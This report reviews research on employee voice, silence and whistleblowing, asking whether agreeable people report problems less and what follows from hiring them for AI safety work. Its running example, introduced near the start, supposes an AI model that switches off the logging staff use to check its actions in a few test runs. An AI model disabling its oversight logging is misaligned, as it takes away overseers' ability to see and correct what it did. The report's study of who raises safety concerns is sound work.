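# Who speaks up about safety, and what follows from selecting for agreeable researchers

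## What counts as speaking up, and what does "agreeable" mean?

Speaking up at work means noticing a problem and telling someone who could act on it. Since the 1980s, psychologists and management researchers have asked why some employees do this while others who have seen the same problem say nothing. The question matters wherever an organisation's mistakes can hurt people outside it, as in hospitals, government agencies and the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI). One hypothesis about AI companies is that agreeable people tend to keep quiet about problems, and that employers tend to pick agreeable people for safety work, which means finding and preventing harmful behaviour in AI systems. Testing either part requires first settling what "speaking up" and "agreeable" mean, and researchers have used both terms in several ways.

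Suppose a researcher is testing a new AI model two days before its release. In 3 of 200 test runs, the model switches off the logging that lets staff check what it did. The cause may be a quirk of the test, and finding out would take a week. Her manager has approved the launch, her colleagues have worked towards it for months, and nobody else seems to have looked at these runs. She could raise the result at the release meeting, mention it to a friend on another team, write to the board, ring a regulator, or file the logs and say nothing.

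### Voice and silence

Management researchers call speaking up at work "voice". Morrison (2014), in *Employee Voice and Silence*, described upward voice as voluntarily passing suggestions, concerns, information about problems or opinions to someone higher up. Morrison (2022), a later review with the same main title, limits the term to informal, discretionary, upward communication, which excludes talk among peers and anything said to outsiders. This report uses the term slightly more broadly, to mean raising a suggestion, concern or objection with anyone inside the organisation who could act on it. That includes a word with the engineer who controls the release, but not grumbling to a friend who can do nothing about it.

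Researchers also divide voice by content. Promotive voice proposes an improvement, such as a better way to run the tests next time. Prohibitive voice warns of a harmful practice or a failure, and is the kind needed at the release meeting. *Psychometric Validation of the Dutch Version of the Promotive and Prohibitive Voice Scale* (Sijbom and Koen, 2021) prints all ten statements of the standard questionnaire, five for each kind, which employees rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The promotive statements describe uncontroversial behaviour, such as making suggestions, proposing projects and helping the unit reach its goals. Three of the five prohibitive statements mention friction: the employee speaks honestly even when others dissent, voices an opinion even if it would embarrass someone, and points out problems "even if that would hamper relationships with other colleagues".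 A sample of 121 Dutch consultancy employees averaged 3.85 for promotive voice and 3.45 for prohibitive voice.

That wording matters for any study of personality because someone who hates embarrassing a colleague will almost by definition rate herself low on the prohibitive statements. If agreeable people score low on this scale, the wording may account for some of the gap.

Silence means knowingly withholding a concern from people who could act on it. If the researcher had never opened the three logs, she would have had nothing to withhold and so would not count as silent. A person can also make many suggestions and still keep one frightening result to herself. Sijbom and Koen therefore treat voice and silence as separate dimensions rather than two ends of one scale. A low voice score does not prove that an employee is withholding anything.

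### Whistleblowing

Scholars agree less about what counts as whistleblowing. Near and Miceli, in *Organizational Dissidence* (1985), defined it as current or former members of an organisation disclosing "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" under their employer's control to people or organisations that may be able to do something about them. This definition includes reports to a company's own ethics office, though some earlier writers had wanted to reserve the word for complaints to outsiders. Near and Miceli replied that a report to anyone may be threatening enough, because it shows that somebody knows of the wrongdoing and means to stop it. They added that researchers would have to study both internal and external reporting to find out whether the two really differ.

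Jubb, in *Whistleblowing* (1999), argued for limiting the term to deliberate, non-obligatory disclosures that get onto the public record and go to an outside body that could put things right. Fischer, Thielmann and Gollwitzer (2024), in *The role of personality in whistleblowing*, adopt Jubb's definition, which excludes reports to a supervisor or the personnel department. Two of the three, Fischer and Gollwitzer (2025), went back to Near and Miceli's definition in *Personality Effects on Two Types of Whistleblowing Decisions* and counted internal reports, so their two papers use "whistleblowing" to mean different acts.

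From here on, this report uses "whistleblowing" in Near and Miceli's sense, which is the usual one in this literature. *Snitches Get Stitches and End Up in Ditches* (Nicholls, Fairs and colleagues, 2021), a review of 217 studies, calls it widely used and accepted. Internal reporting means telling someone inside the organisation, and external reporting means telling an outsider such as a regulator or a journalist.

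An act can be voice, whistleblowing, or both. Whistleblowing requires wrongdoing, or at least something the reporter believes to be wrongdoing, and Near and Miceli exclude mere suggestions for improvement. A puzzling test result is not wrongdoing, so when the researcher objects at the release meeting, she is using prohibitive voice but not blowing the whistle. If her manager then tells her to drop the three runs from the safety report that the company will publish, taking that to the board would be both voice and whistleblowing, while taking it to a regulator would be only whistleblowing.

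### How often people report

The main quantity of interest is the reporting probability, the chance that someone who notices a serious problem reports it to a person who can act. Two workplace surveys give a rough idea of its size.

In *Does Type of Wrongdoing Affect the Whistle-Blowing Process?* (2004), Near and colleagues asked employees at a large US military base what wrongdoing they had seen and what they had done about it. According to Fischer and colleagues, 26% of employees who had observed wrongdoing reported it. Employees were less likely to report safety problems, theft, waste or discrimination than mismanagement or sexual harassment. The main reason people gave for not reporting was that they thought nothing could be done.

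The other survey is much larger. Brown, Mazurski and Olsen (2008), in *Whistleblowing in the Australian Public Sector*, analysed answers from 7,663 public employees in 118 agencies, about a third of those who received the questionnaire. Of these, 5,473 had direct evidence from the previous two years of at least one of 38 kinds of wrongdoing, and 2,146 (39%) of that group had formally reported the most serious thing they saw. The questionnaire's instructions excluded talking to family or co-workers from formal reporting. The 39% includes managers who passed a matter on simply as part of their job and employees with a purely personal grievance, and it falls quickly under stricter definitions.

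| Who counts as having reported | People | Share of the 5,473 observers |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who made a formal report | 2,146 | 39% |
| Only those who reported outside their normal job role | 1,497 | 27% |
| Of these, only those whose report went beyond a personnel grievance | 913 | 17% |
| Of these, only those who involved an outside body at any stage | about 90 | under 2% |

The last row follows from another result in the same book, that 9.7% of such public-interest whistleblowing involved an external body at some point. This row is the closest to Jubb's definition but still counts too much, since fewer than 1% of whistleblowers went to the media. Depending on the definition, the "whistleblowing rate" for the same workplaces over the same two years can therefore be 2% or 39%.

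Not all of the other 61% were silent. Among employees who had seen something they considered very or extremely serious, 29% neither reported it nor did anything else about it. The more serious people thought a matter was, the more likely they were to report it.

It is doubtful how far these numbers apply to the researcher with her three test runs. The most common kinds of wrongdoing in the Australian survey were covering up poor performance, bullying and favouritism. These are familiar, and most people recognise them as wrong when they see them, whereas an ambiguous measurement is harder to judge. The survey also covered only current staff, so it missed anyone who had reported something and then left. An advantage of both this survey and the military one is that respondents reported what they had actually done. In more than half of the studies that Nicholls and colleagues reviewed, participants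 responded to a hypothetical case, and what people say they would do is a weak guide to what they do.

### Two traits with one name

Psychologists usually measure personality by asking people how well short statements describe them. The standard model, the Big Five, grew out of research on the words people use to describe one another's characters. Its traits are openness (intellectual, unconventional), conscientiousness (organised, precise), extraversion (sociable, talkative), agreeableness (sympathetic, kind) and neuroticism (moody, temperamental). Later work on the vocabularies of several languages pointed to six traits, and Michael Ashton and Kibeom Lee built the HEXACO model on that result. The name stands for Honesty-Humility, Emotionality, eXtraversion, Agreeableness, Conscientiousness and Openness to experience. Extraversion, conscientiousness and openness are much the same in both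 models, but agreeableness differs.

In the Big Five, agreeableness covers most of the ways of being good to other people. HEXACO divides that category, separating Honesty-Humility, which is about fairness and sincerity, from a narrower agreeableness, which is about patience and forgiveness. Ashton and Lee, quoted by Fischer and Gollwitzer, define Honesty-Humility as the tendency to cooperate with others even when you could exploit them and get away with it, and HEXACO agreeableness as the tendency to cooperate with others even when they may be exploiting you.

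Some invented statements illustrate the difference. Agreeing with "I feel for people who are having a hard time" would raise a person's score on Big Five agreeableness. "When someone treats me unfairly, I soon get over it" belongs to HEXACO agreeableness, and "I would point out a billing error in my favour even if nobody could ever trace it" belongs to Honesty-Humility. A short-tempered researcher who holds grudges and has a strict sense of fairness would score low on HEXACO agreeableness and high on Honesty-Humility, and her Big Five agreeableness could fall anywhere in the middle. If she objected at the release meeting, her case might be evidence in a HEXACO study that disagreeable people speak up, while a Big Five study might show no link. A finding about "agreeableness" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which model it comes from.

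In everyday speech, a manager who calls someone agreeable may mean that she is kind, that she is polite, or that she does what others want. Kindness could lead the researcher to object because users might get hurt, or to hold back because her colleagues are exhausted and want to ship. Politeness mostly affects how she objects, for example in private and with an apology for the timing. Only compliance, the readiness to go along with others, clearly inclines her to let the launch proceed. The claim that agreeable people stay silent sounds most obvious when "agreeable" means "compliant", but then it is nearly a tautology.

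### Reading a correlation

Most of the evidence on personality and speaking up consists of correlation coefficients, written r, which range from −1 to 1. At 0 two measurements have no straight-line relation, at 1 they rise together exactly along a straight line, and at −1 one falls exactly along a straight line as the other rises. The square of r is the share of the variation in one measurement that goes along with variation in the other.

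Small correlations are easier to picture as numbers of people. If 200 employees have each noticed a problem, 78 would report it at the Australian rate of 39%. The table splits these employees into a lower and a higher half of 100 each, based on their score on some trait. It shows how many in each half would report the problem if r were the correlation between being in the higher half and reporting. The labels come from Fischer and colleagues.

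| r | Label | Variation shared | Reporters in the lower half | Reporters in the higher half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | very small | 0.25% | 37 of 100 | 41 of 100 |
| 0.10 | small | 1% | 34 of 100 | 44 of 100 |
| 0.30 | large | 9% | 24 of 100 | 54 of 100 |

If r is negative, the last two columns swap. Even at an r of 0.30, which counts as large in this field, 46 of the 100 people in the higher half do not report, so nobody could use the trait to tell whether a particular researcher will object. Across a large workforce, though, an r of 0.10 would still mean ten more reports for every hundred people who noticed something.

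Sample size matters as much as the size of the correlation. If a study of 100 people finds an r of 0.10, the true value could plausibly lie between about −0.10 and 0.29. With 700 people, the range narrows to roughly 0.03 to 0.17. In very large surveys, a correlation can be statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce it, and still be too small to matter. A correlation also doesn't show which way the influence runs. Someone who has objected once and come to no harm may well describe herself as bolder on her next personality questionnaire.

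## Who raises concerns with colleagues and managers?

The idea that agreeable people keep quiet at work rests partly on a laboratory study of 276 American university students. In *Voice and cooperative behavior as contrasting forms of contextual performance*, LePine and Van Dyne (2001) compared how well the students did a task, how much they cooperated, and how much they used voice, defined as "constructive change-oriented communication". Students who scored higher on Big Five agreeableness cooperated more and used voice less. Extraverted and conscientious students spoke up more. Neurotic students spoke up less, according to a summary in Li and Xu's (2020) *Extraversion, Neuroticism, and Employee Voice*. Cognitive ability had more to do with how well students did the task than with whether they spoke up.

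In a laboratory everyone faces much the same situation, so differences between bosses can't explain why some students stay quiet. But the students' careers did not depend on the exercise, and giving a warning is less risky when nobody can hold it against you later. The sample of 276 people was also fairly small, so a correlation has to reach roughly 0.12 in either direction before researchers would normally rule out chance.

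### How researchers measure voice

Researchers mostly use questionnaires to study speaking up at work, which they call voice. Van Dyne and LePine (1998), in *Helping and voice extra-role behaviors*, followed 597 employees over six months and collected ratings from the employees, their peers and their supervisors. All three groups distinguished voice from helping, so people at work seem to notice that a helpful colleague may rarely challenge anything. Many later researchers reused their questionnaire statements about voice. Li and Xu, for example, had bank managers judge on a seven-point scale whether an employee "develops and makes recommendations concerning issues that affect this work group".

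That statement describes making suggestions, so someone could get the top score on it without ever telling a manager that a launch should be delayed. The ten-statement questionnaire that separates promotive from prohibitive voice comes closer to measuring whether people raise such concerns, but even its prohibitive half covers many ordinary workplace problems. One of its prohibitive statements, as printed in *Does justice matter in voice?*, is "Advise other colleagues against undesirable behaviors that would hamper job performance", which would fit telling a teammate to stop arriving late. Researchers also haven't settled on one instrument. Among 76 healthcare studies in *An integrative systematic review of employee silence and voice in healthcare* (2023), six used the Van Dyne and LePine scale and six used the ten-statement one.

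Another problem with nearly all of these scales is that they measure how much a person speaks up, rather than her reporting probability, which is how likely she is to raise a serious problem once she has noticed it. If one tester notices ten serious problems in a year and raises four, while another notices four and raises three, the first will probably get the higher voice rating because people heard from her more often. But her reporting probability is only 40%, compared with 75% for her colleague. Any trait that makes people look harder for problems, as conscientiousness plausibly does, could therefore raise voice scores without making anyone more likely to report the problems they notice.

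### What happens when studies are pooled

Individual studies differ on which Big Five traits predict speaking up. Li and Xu describe a survey of 334 professionals taking management courses in Greece, in which conscientious people spoke up more to their supervisors and neurotic people less, but extraversion made no clear difference. In another study, researchers recorded how often 244 business students and undergraduates spoke up in class. Extraversion and conscientiousness predicted speaking up, but neuroticism did not.

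A meta-analysis deals with such disagreements by averaging the results of many studies, giving larger samples more weight. In a 2017 doctoral dissertation, Wilmot gathered meta-analytic results on all five traits for change-oriented citizenship, a behavior closely related to voice that consists of voluntary efforts to improve how work gets done. The table shows these results alongside a pooled figure for voice itself, from a later review of extraversion alone. The last row adds a comparison with helping colleagues.

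| Big Five trait | Behaviour | Samples | People | Pooled r | 95% confidence interval | Corrected r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | Voice | 8 | 2,152 | 0.18 | 0.13 to 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Extraversion | Change-oriented citizenship | 6 | 1,144 | 0.10 | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Openness | Change-oriented citizenship | 19 | 3,761 | 0.11 | 0.07 to 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Conscientiousness | Change-oriented citizenship | 17 | 2,629 | 0.08 | 0.03 to 0.13 | 0.12 |
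| Emotional stability (low neuroticism) | Change-oriented citizenship | 7 | 1,732 | 0.06 | −0.01 to 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Agreeableness | Change-oriented citizenship | 8 | 1,396 | −0.02 | −0.10 to 0.06 | −0.03 |
| Agreeableness | Helping colleagues | 19 | 5,608 | 0.13 | 0.10 to 0.16 | 0.19 |

The last column corrects for measurement error in the questionnaires, which makes correlations look weaker than they are. The correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, where a reliability of 1 would mean a measure free of random error. For example, with reliabilities of 0.78 for the trait and 0.86 for voice, 0.18 becomes 0.18 / √(0.78 × 0.86) = 0.22. The corrected figure better shows how strongly personality and behaviour are related, but an employer who had only the questionnaire scores would have to rely on the uncorrected one.

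When the studies are pooled, there is no clear negative link between agreeableness and speaking up. The average correlation is −0.02, and the interval around it runs from slightly negative to slightly positive. Among the 200 employees from the previous section, 78 of whom report a problem, that correlation would mean about 40 reporters in the less agreeable half and 38 in the more agreeable half. For extraversion, with a correlation of 0.18, there would be about 30 in the less extraverted half and 48 in the more extraverted half. These estimates assume that the correlations with voice ratings also hold for reporting serious problems, which nobody has shown.

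Part of the 2001 result does hold up. Agreeable people help their colleagues more, but they are no more likely to challenge how things are done. An employer who picks people for being pleasant to work with will get somewhat more help and, on average, about the same amount of challenge.

The correlation between agreeableness and voice also varies a good deal between settings. Wilmot's credibility interval, which estimates this variation, runs from −0.18 to 0.12, so agreeable people probably speak up less in some workplaces and more in others. *Personality and Participative Climate* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2014) found, in a sample of Chinese workers and their managers, that the link depended on how participative the work group's climate was, which roughly means how far employees share in decisions. This may account for the difference between workplaces. Perhaps accommodating people speak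 up where the group expects it and hold back where it does not.

Other meta-analyses also link extraversion to voice. A 2018 meta-analysis of voice and creativity found that openness, extraversion and conscientiousness were good predictors of both, and did not list agreeableness among them. *A Meta-Analysis of Voice and Its Promotive and Prohibitive Forms* (Chamberlin, Newton and Lepine, 2017) covered a wide range of possible causes of voice. Li and Xu report that it found extraversion to be the most relevant of the Big Five traits and neuroticism the least.

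Extraversion may also affect whether people's attitudes to their jobs influence how much they speak up. In *Speaking up at work*, Tedone and Bruk-Lee (2021) surveyed 284 people working in the United States. Satisfied employees spoke up more and those thinking of leaving spoke up less, but only among those with low or moderate extraversion. If this holds elsewhere, a reserved researcher who is unhappy in her job is more likely to leave a concern unraised than an equally unhappy outgoing one. However, the survey measured everything at one time, so it cannot rule out that people became dissatisfied because nobody listened to them.

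### Proactive personality and the risk of circularity

Li and Xu report that Chamberlin and colleagues found personality explains almost a fifth of the variation in voice. The Big Five figures above account for only about 10%, which comes from squaring the corrected correlations, using the larger one for extraversion, and adding them up. Even that assumes the five traits are entirely independent of one another. Narrower dispositions must account for the rest. When Chamberlin and colleagues compared the dispositions they had pooled, personal initiative, the habit of starting things without being told to, was by far the most important.

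Proactive personality is closely related to personal initiative, and its questionnaires ask people whether they fix things they don't like. Someone who agrees is more or less describing herself as a person who speaks up. *Employee proactivity in organizations* (Thomas, Whitman and Viswesvaran, 2010) pooled 103 independent samples on proactive personality, personal initiative, voice and taking charge, and found evidence that all four differ from the Big Five. However, a larger meta-analysis, with 163 samples and 36,079 people, found that proactive personality correlated highly with the Big Five and had very little or no predictive value beyond them. It also found voice, taking charge and initiative so strongly related that it treated them, to some extent, as the same thing.

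Proactive personality may well predict voice better than agreeableness or extraversion does, but partly because measuring it comes close to measuring voice itself. A manager who learns that proactive people speak up therefore learns little about why they do, or about whom to worry about.

Xie, Chu, Zhang and Huang (2014), as summarised in SBP Journal's *Featured Topic* on voice, suggest why proactive employees speak up more. These employees had more confidence in their ability to speak up effectively, and this confidence accounted for the link between being proactive and speaking up. The effect also depended on how much employees felt their manager delegated to them.

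A 2026 meta-analysis, *A meta-analytic structural equation modeling analysis of the relationship between voice behavior, transformational leadership, and psychological capital*, supports the same conclusion. Psychological capital combines hope, optimism, resilience and confidence in one's own abilities. Its pooled correlation with voice was 0.56, about three times the figure for extraversion. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because when the same employee answers both questionnaires, a good mood or a flattering self-image raises both scores. Causation may also run the other way, with successful warnings making employees more confident.

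A single disposition can contribute only modestly to voice. *Inclusive leadership and voice behavior among early-career nurses* (2026) found that proactive nurses respond more strongly to leaders who invite their input, but this difference explained only 1.29 percentage points of the variation in voice. Inclusive leadership went with more voice among nurses of low, average and high proactivity alike, and the researchers advise against using personality scores in recruitment on the basis of their results. A cautious temperament evidently doesn't have to make people quiet. *How does uncertainty avoidance affect employee voice behavior* (2025) surveyed 417 Chinese employees and found that those who disliked uncertainty were more engaged in their work and, through that, made more suggestions.

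### Warnings compared with suggestions

Most of the evidence so far concerns voice in general, which in practice tends to mean making suggestions. A tester's request to delay a release is less welcome than a suggestion. The closest behaviour that researchers have measured often enough to compare is prohibitive voice.

There are few studies on the Big Five. Li and Xu describe a study of 203 employees and their supervisors at a Chinese information technology company. Extraverted and conscientious employees used more prohibitive voice, and neurotic employees used less. The pattern is much the same for voice in general, except that neuroticism seems to matter more for prohibitive voice. The summary mentions no link with agreeableness. Neuroticism could plausibly affect whether people give warnings, since anxious people have more reason to dread the reaction. But they may also be quicker to see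 what could go wrong, and a voice score would mix the two effects.

Another survey, of 171 employees at ten service organisations, looked at combinations of traits rather than single traits. No single trait was enough to produce either kind of voice. Three combinations went with promotive voice and four with prohibitive voice. The approach has some appeal because a kind, very outgoing person may behave quite differently from a kind, shy one. But splitting five traits into high and low gives 32 possible combinations, with an average of about five people in each. Researchers would need to find the same combinations in a new sample before relying on them.

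Chamberlin and colleagues compared promotive and prohibitive voice on a larger scale and found that more than a third of the causes they examined had different associations with the two. These were core self-evaluations (a person's basic confidence in her worth and ability), felt responsibility, commitment to the organisation, detachment, psychological safety, ethical leadership and the openness of leaders. Core self-evaluations are the only personality trait among them. The others concern how employees relate to the job and how leaders behave. None of the Big Five traits is on the list, which could mean that they affect suggestions and warnings about equally, or only that too few studies had measured them to reveal a difference.

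They also found that the two forms relate differently to job performance, which in this kind of research usually means the manager's rating. Employees who used more promotive voice tended to perform better, while those who used more prohibitive voice tended to perform worse. Voice in general had a moderate positive association with performance, but this disappeared once the researchers took account of how well people did their core tasks and how much else they did for the organisation. So employees seem to get little separate credit for speaking up, and those who raise warnings may even be rated lower for it.

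The obvious explanation for the correlation is that managers mark people down for unwelcome news, which would be worrying for safety. But there are other possible causes. A badly run unit gives its staff more to warn about and also makes it harder for them to do well. Some people who struggle with their own work may blame problems elsewhere. To separate these explanations, researchers could have managers rate employees who have done identical work, only one of whom has raised a concern.

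### When supervisors do the rating

When people rate both their own personality and how often they speak up, the two ratings can correlate simply because both reflect their self-image. Someone who likes to think of herself as bold will tick both "talkative" and "speaks up". Supervisor ratings avoid this problem and usually give smaller correlations. For overall job performance, the pooled correlation with extraversion is 0.22 when employees rate themselves and 0.12 when their supervisors rate them. Correlations between personality and speaking up probably shrink in the same way.

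Lee and colleagues used supervisors' ratings throughout and still found that both agreeableness and extraversion were related to voice. They also distinguished prosocial voice, which aims to help; acquiescent voice, which goes along with others out of resignation; and defensive voice, which protects the speaker. A supervisor filling in a vague questionnaire might count "looks fine to me" at a release meeting as voice. A separate study of American executives, which Li and Xu also describe, divided voice into supportive, constructive, defensive and destructive forms, and each of the Big Five traits had a different pattern of relationships with them. Whether agreeable people "speak up less" therefore depends a good deal on whether agreeing out loud counts as voice.

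Li and Xu asked 435 employees of a Chinese state-owned bank about their personality and, three weeks later, about how emotionally exhausted they were. The employees' 58 supervisors then rated how much each employee spoke up. Extraverted employees were less exhausted and neurotic employees more so, and supervisors rated exhausted employees as speaking up less. Self-image alone can't explain the link between exhaustion and speaking up, because employees reported their own exhaustion while supervisors rated how much they spoke up.

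Differences between supervisors accounted for 44% of the variation in the voice ratings, with some managers giving nearly everyone high marks and others giving nearly everyone low ones. By comparison, a correlation of 0.18 accounts for about 3% of the variation. Part of the 44% may reflect real differences in how easy it is to speak up in each branch, and part may reflect some managers rating more generously than others. If a study compares employees across branches without adjusting for this, employees with lenient managers could appear more outspoken than they are.

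More basically, supervisors can rate only what they hear about. An employee who takes a concern to the engineer in charge of a system may look quiet to her manager, who also can't know about any concern she keeps to herself.

### Silence has partly different causes

Because others can't see withheld concerns, research on silence relies largely on employees' own reports. A meta-analysis of 168 independent samples and 63,134 employees found that silence was related to individual dispositions, leaders' behavior and how people saw their jobs. Among the causes that silence and voice share, autonomy, the freedom to decide how to do one's work, accounted for a large part of the explained variation in voice, while psychological safety accounted for a large part of the explained variation in silence.

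They interpreted this through an older theory of two motivational systems, one that responds to possible rewards and gets people to act, and another that responds to threats and holds them back. On this account, giving a researcher more freedom might lead her to make more suggestions but leave her just as afraid to mention a result that would embarrass her manager. *Associations between burnout, employee silence and voice* (2025), another meta-analysis, also supports treating silence and voice separately, since burnout was more strongly associated with silence than with voice. This association doesn't show whether burnout makes people stay silent or staying silent wears them out.

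Silence seems a better place than voice to look for an effect of agreeableness, because a silence score doesn't depend on how many ideas a person has. But this is where the pooled evidence is weakest. The researchers checked their data for publication bias, the tendency to publish striking results more often than null ones. They found no serious sign of it except in the studies on neuroticism and agreeableness. If a few small studies that found no correlation were never published, the pooled correlation between agreeableness and silence will look stronger than it is.

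A single silence score can also mislead because people withhold concerns for different reasons. Some are afraid, some have concluded that nothing will change, and others want to protect a colleague. The meta-analysis found that the associations differed between forms of silence. An agreeable researcher might be no more fearful than her colleagues but still not mention the three test runs because the person who wrote the logging code is already in trouble. Averaging her answers about fear with her answers about protecting others could hide the kind of silence that her agreeableness would predict.

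## Who blows the whistle?

Much of the behavior measured in studies of voice is mild, such as making suggestions. Whistleblowing means accusing someone of wrongdoing, and people who do it can lose their jobs or friends. Agreeableness might therefore matter a great deal to whistleblowing, even though its link to voice is near zero.

Few researchers have studied whether personality predicts whistleblowing. For the doctoral dissertation *Personality and Whistleblowing*, Fischer (2023) searched three databases for published articles on whistleblowing and the Big Five or HEXACO traits and found four, one of which had not measured any of these traits. An influential meta-analysis of whistleblowing by Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005) covers characteristics such as age, gender and job satisfaction but no personality traits. With so little evidence, a single study can change the overall conclusion,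 so it matters a lot whether its participants remembered a real case, faced a staged one or only imagined one.

### What people remember doing

The claim that disagreeable people are more likely to blow the whistle comes partly from a survey of about 500 Norwegian municipal employees by Brita Bjørkelo and colleagues (2010). The employees filled in a Big Five questionnaire, read a definition of whistleblowing, and said whether they had done it never, once or more than once. Bartuli, Djawadi and Fahr (2016), in *Business Ethics in Organizations*, cite the survey as finding that people "high in Extraversion and low in Agreeableness" are more prone to report. But Fischer and colleagues put the survey's correlation between whistleblowing and agreeableness at only −0.05, compared with 0.26 for extraversion. Both figures are approximate because they had to estimate them from a different statistic.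 In a sample of 500, a correlation of −0.05 could easily be due to chance.

The two accounts differ because the negative result comes from a regression, which compares people who are alike on the other traits in the analysis. A plain correlation compares people as they are. If agreeable people also tend to be somewhat extraverted, their extraversion makes them more likely to report, and this can hide a negative effect of agreeableness itself. With only two traits, the standardised regression coefficient for agreeableness is

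(r_AW − r_EW × r_AE) / (1 − r_AE²),

where r_AW and r_EW are the correlations of agreeableness and extraversion with whistleblowing, and r_AE is the correlation between the two traits. Suppose r_AE were 0.3. The coefficient would then be (−0.05 − 0.26 × 0.3) / (1 − 0.09) = −0.14, nearly three times the plain correlation. The 0.3 is only an illustration, and the Norwegian analysis used a different kind of regression, but the same thing probably happened there.

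Which number matters depends on how an employer hires. An employer who simply hires agreeable people also gets whatever extraversion they have, so the −0.05 applies and the effect on reporting would be tiny. The regression is closer to the case of an employer who chooses the more agreeable of two equally outgoing candidates. Someone who cites the Norwegian survey as showing that agreeable people stay silent is assuming this second case, usually without saying so.

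Another limitation of the survey is that, as Fischer describes the question, employees who had never seen wrongdoing would also have answered "never". Outgoing people talk to more colleagues and may hear about more misconduct. That would produce a correlation between extraversion and reporting even if they were no more likely than others to report what they knew. Job position may matter in a similar way. A notice of Bjørkelo's doctoral thesis, Tidsskrift for Norsk psykologforening's *Varsling på arbeidsplassen* (2010), lists both job position and personal manner as affecting whether an employee reports.

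The other main recall study concerns proactive personality, the tendency to change one's surroundings instead of adapting to them. *Predicting employee reactions to perceived organizational wrongdoing* (Miceli, Near and colleagues, 2012) used a survey of more than 3,000 members of organisations in the United States. Fischer and colleagues used its figures to calculate a correlation of 0.25 between proactive personality and whistleblowing. As with voice, the link is probably partly circular. According to The Psychologist, Miceli and colleagues recommended that organisations teach staff what counts as enough evidence to speak out and strengthen their sense of leverage, neither of which requires a different kind of employee.

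In a newer recall study in Fischer's dissertation, Fischer, Göritz and Gollwitzer tried to separate noticing wrongdoing from reporting it. They treated whistleblowing as a process in which people first see something wrong, then decide whether to report it, and then choose between confronting the wrongdoer, telling someone inside the organisation and telling an outsider. The researchers predicted that people high in Honesty-Humility might notice more wrongdoing because their standards are higher, or less because they choose to work in cleaner organisations. They found links, some of them considerable, between different stages and Honesty-Humility, Emotionality, Agreeableness and Conscientiousness. The reported links don't include Extraversion, the strongest trait in Norway.

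### Staged wrongdoing

In a laboratory, researchers can show everyone the same thing, so differences in what people see don't affect who reports it. They can also watch what people do instead of relying on people's memories.

In a laboratory experiment in Amsterdam, a stern, formally dressed experimenter met 149 students one at a time and asked each to name a few fellow students. He described a study in which people had been completely isolated, unable to see or hear. They had panicked, some had hallucinated, and the researchers had carried on when two asked to stop. He said he wanted to repeat the study with students, and asked each participant to write a message persuading the students they had named to take part. The message had to include at least two words such as "exciting" or "superb" and could not mention the risks. The room where participants wrote it had a mailbox and forms from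 a university research committee for reporting the study anonymously.

Of the 149 students, 114 (76.5%) wrote the message, 21 (14.1%) refused and 14 (9.4%) reported the experimenter. None of the six HEXACO traits differed significantly between the three groups. This is weak evidence that personality doesn't matter, because so few students reported the experimenter. An average based on 14 people is uncertain by about half a standard deviation in either direction, so the experiment could only have detected large differences. The correlations Fischer and colleagues calculated were 0.07 for Agreeableness, 0.02 for Honesty-Humility and −0.25 for Emotionality, which in HEXACO covers fearfulness and sentimentality.

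Nine of the 14 people who made a report had first written the message as the experimenter asked, even though it could harm others, and then put a form in the mailbox. So people who obey do not always stay silent. Someone who finds it hard to refuse a person face to face may still report that person if they can do it privately.

Bartuli and colleagues ran an experiment in which reporting cost money. They recruited 222 students at a German university and paired each "manager" with an "employee" in an imaginary company division. Each pair earned 10 units of play money per round by counting digits, with 6 going to the manager and 4 to the employee. From the sixth of the 16 rounds, the manager also received 10 units per round to pass on to a real charity for South African children who had lost their parents to HIV. The manager could instead keep this money in the division, in which case the employee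 got 4 of the 10 units and was the only other person who knew.

An employee who reported the manager saved the charity's money for that round and all later ones. But the headquarters then split up the pair, and the employee's pay fell from 4 to 3 units per round. An employee who reported in round six gave up 4 units in that round and 5 in each of the next ten, for a total of 54 units, or €6.75. Participants earned €15.48 on average.

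In 23 of the 111 pairs, the manager never took the charity's money, so the employee had nothing to report. Of the other 88 employees, 33 (37.5%) reported. Only ten of those 33 did so the first time it happened, and the other 23 shared in the money for a while first.

When the manager first took the money in rounds six to ten, 26 of 59 employees eventually reported it, compared with 7 of 29 when it started later. This difference falls just short of statistical significance. A later start left employees fewer rounds in which to change their minds and less money to save for the charity, although reporting also cost them less by then.

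Those who reported averaged 3.38 on a five-point scale of Honesty-Humility, compared with 3.00 for those who stayed silent. Fischer and colleagues convert this difference into a correlation of 0.30. With 88 people, the true value could plausibly lie between 0.10 and 0.48.

Honesty-Humility probably predicted behavior in the game better because the questionnaire and the game were similar. One statement was about being willing to steal a million dollars if there were no risk of discovery, and the game tested whether people would keep accepting stolen money that nobody could trace. The scale's fairness and greed parts accounted for most of the result. Participants also filled in the questionnaire after playing, so those who had just taken a charity's money may have found it hard to claim that they would never do such a thing. Honesty-Humility may well predict whether someone turns down a share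 of stolen money, but a researcher who finds a troubling test result usually doesn't face that choice. Bartuli and colleagues did not measure agreeableness, so their results can't show whether it matters.

### Imagined cases

Scenario studies cost less to run, so researchers can recruit far more people. Fischer and Gollwitzer had 724 participants complete a HEXACO questionnaire and, a week later, imagine being a doctor in an overcrowded city hospital that was cutting costs and discharging patients very early. Participants decided whether to disclose the practice and, if so, whether to tell someone inside or outside the hospital.

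All six traits together explained 3% of the variation in whether participants disclosed and 4% of the variation in whether they chose internal or external reporting. Agreeableness, which in HEXACO means being patient and forgiving, made no detectable difference to either decision, though the researchers had predicted that agreeable participants would prefer internal reporting. Participants who thought the hospital's conduct was more wrong were more likely to disclose it, with a correlation of 0.20.

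The traits probably explained so little because nearly everyone gave the same answer, which left little variation to explain. The full regression in Fischer's dissertation implies that a participant with average scores on all six traits had about an 88% chance of deciding to disclose. In the Australian public-sector survey, where people described what they had actually done, 39% had reported.

Honesty-Humility did affect whom people chose to tell. Each additional point on the five-point scale multiplied the odds of choosing an internal channel over an external one by 1.57. (The odds are the chance of choosing an internal channel divided by the chance of choosing an external one, so a multiplier of 1 would mean no link.) Helzer and colleagues (2022), whose work Fischer summarises, found something similar when participants imagined working at a technology company and learned more about suspicious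 accounting in each of four rounds. Those with higher Honesty-Humility were more willing to report it to the corporate office, but no more or less willing to report it outside the company, for example to the media. If real employees behave the same way, an organisation full of honest people would hear about its problems before outsiders did, and whether outsiders heard at all would depend on how the organisation responded.

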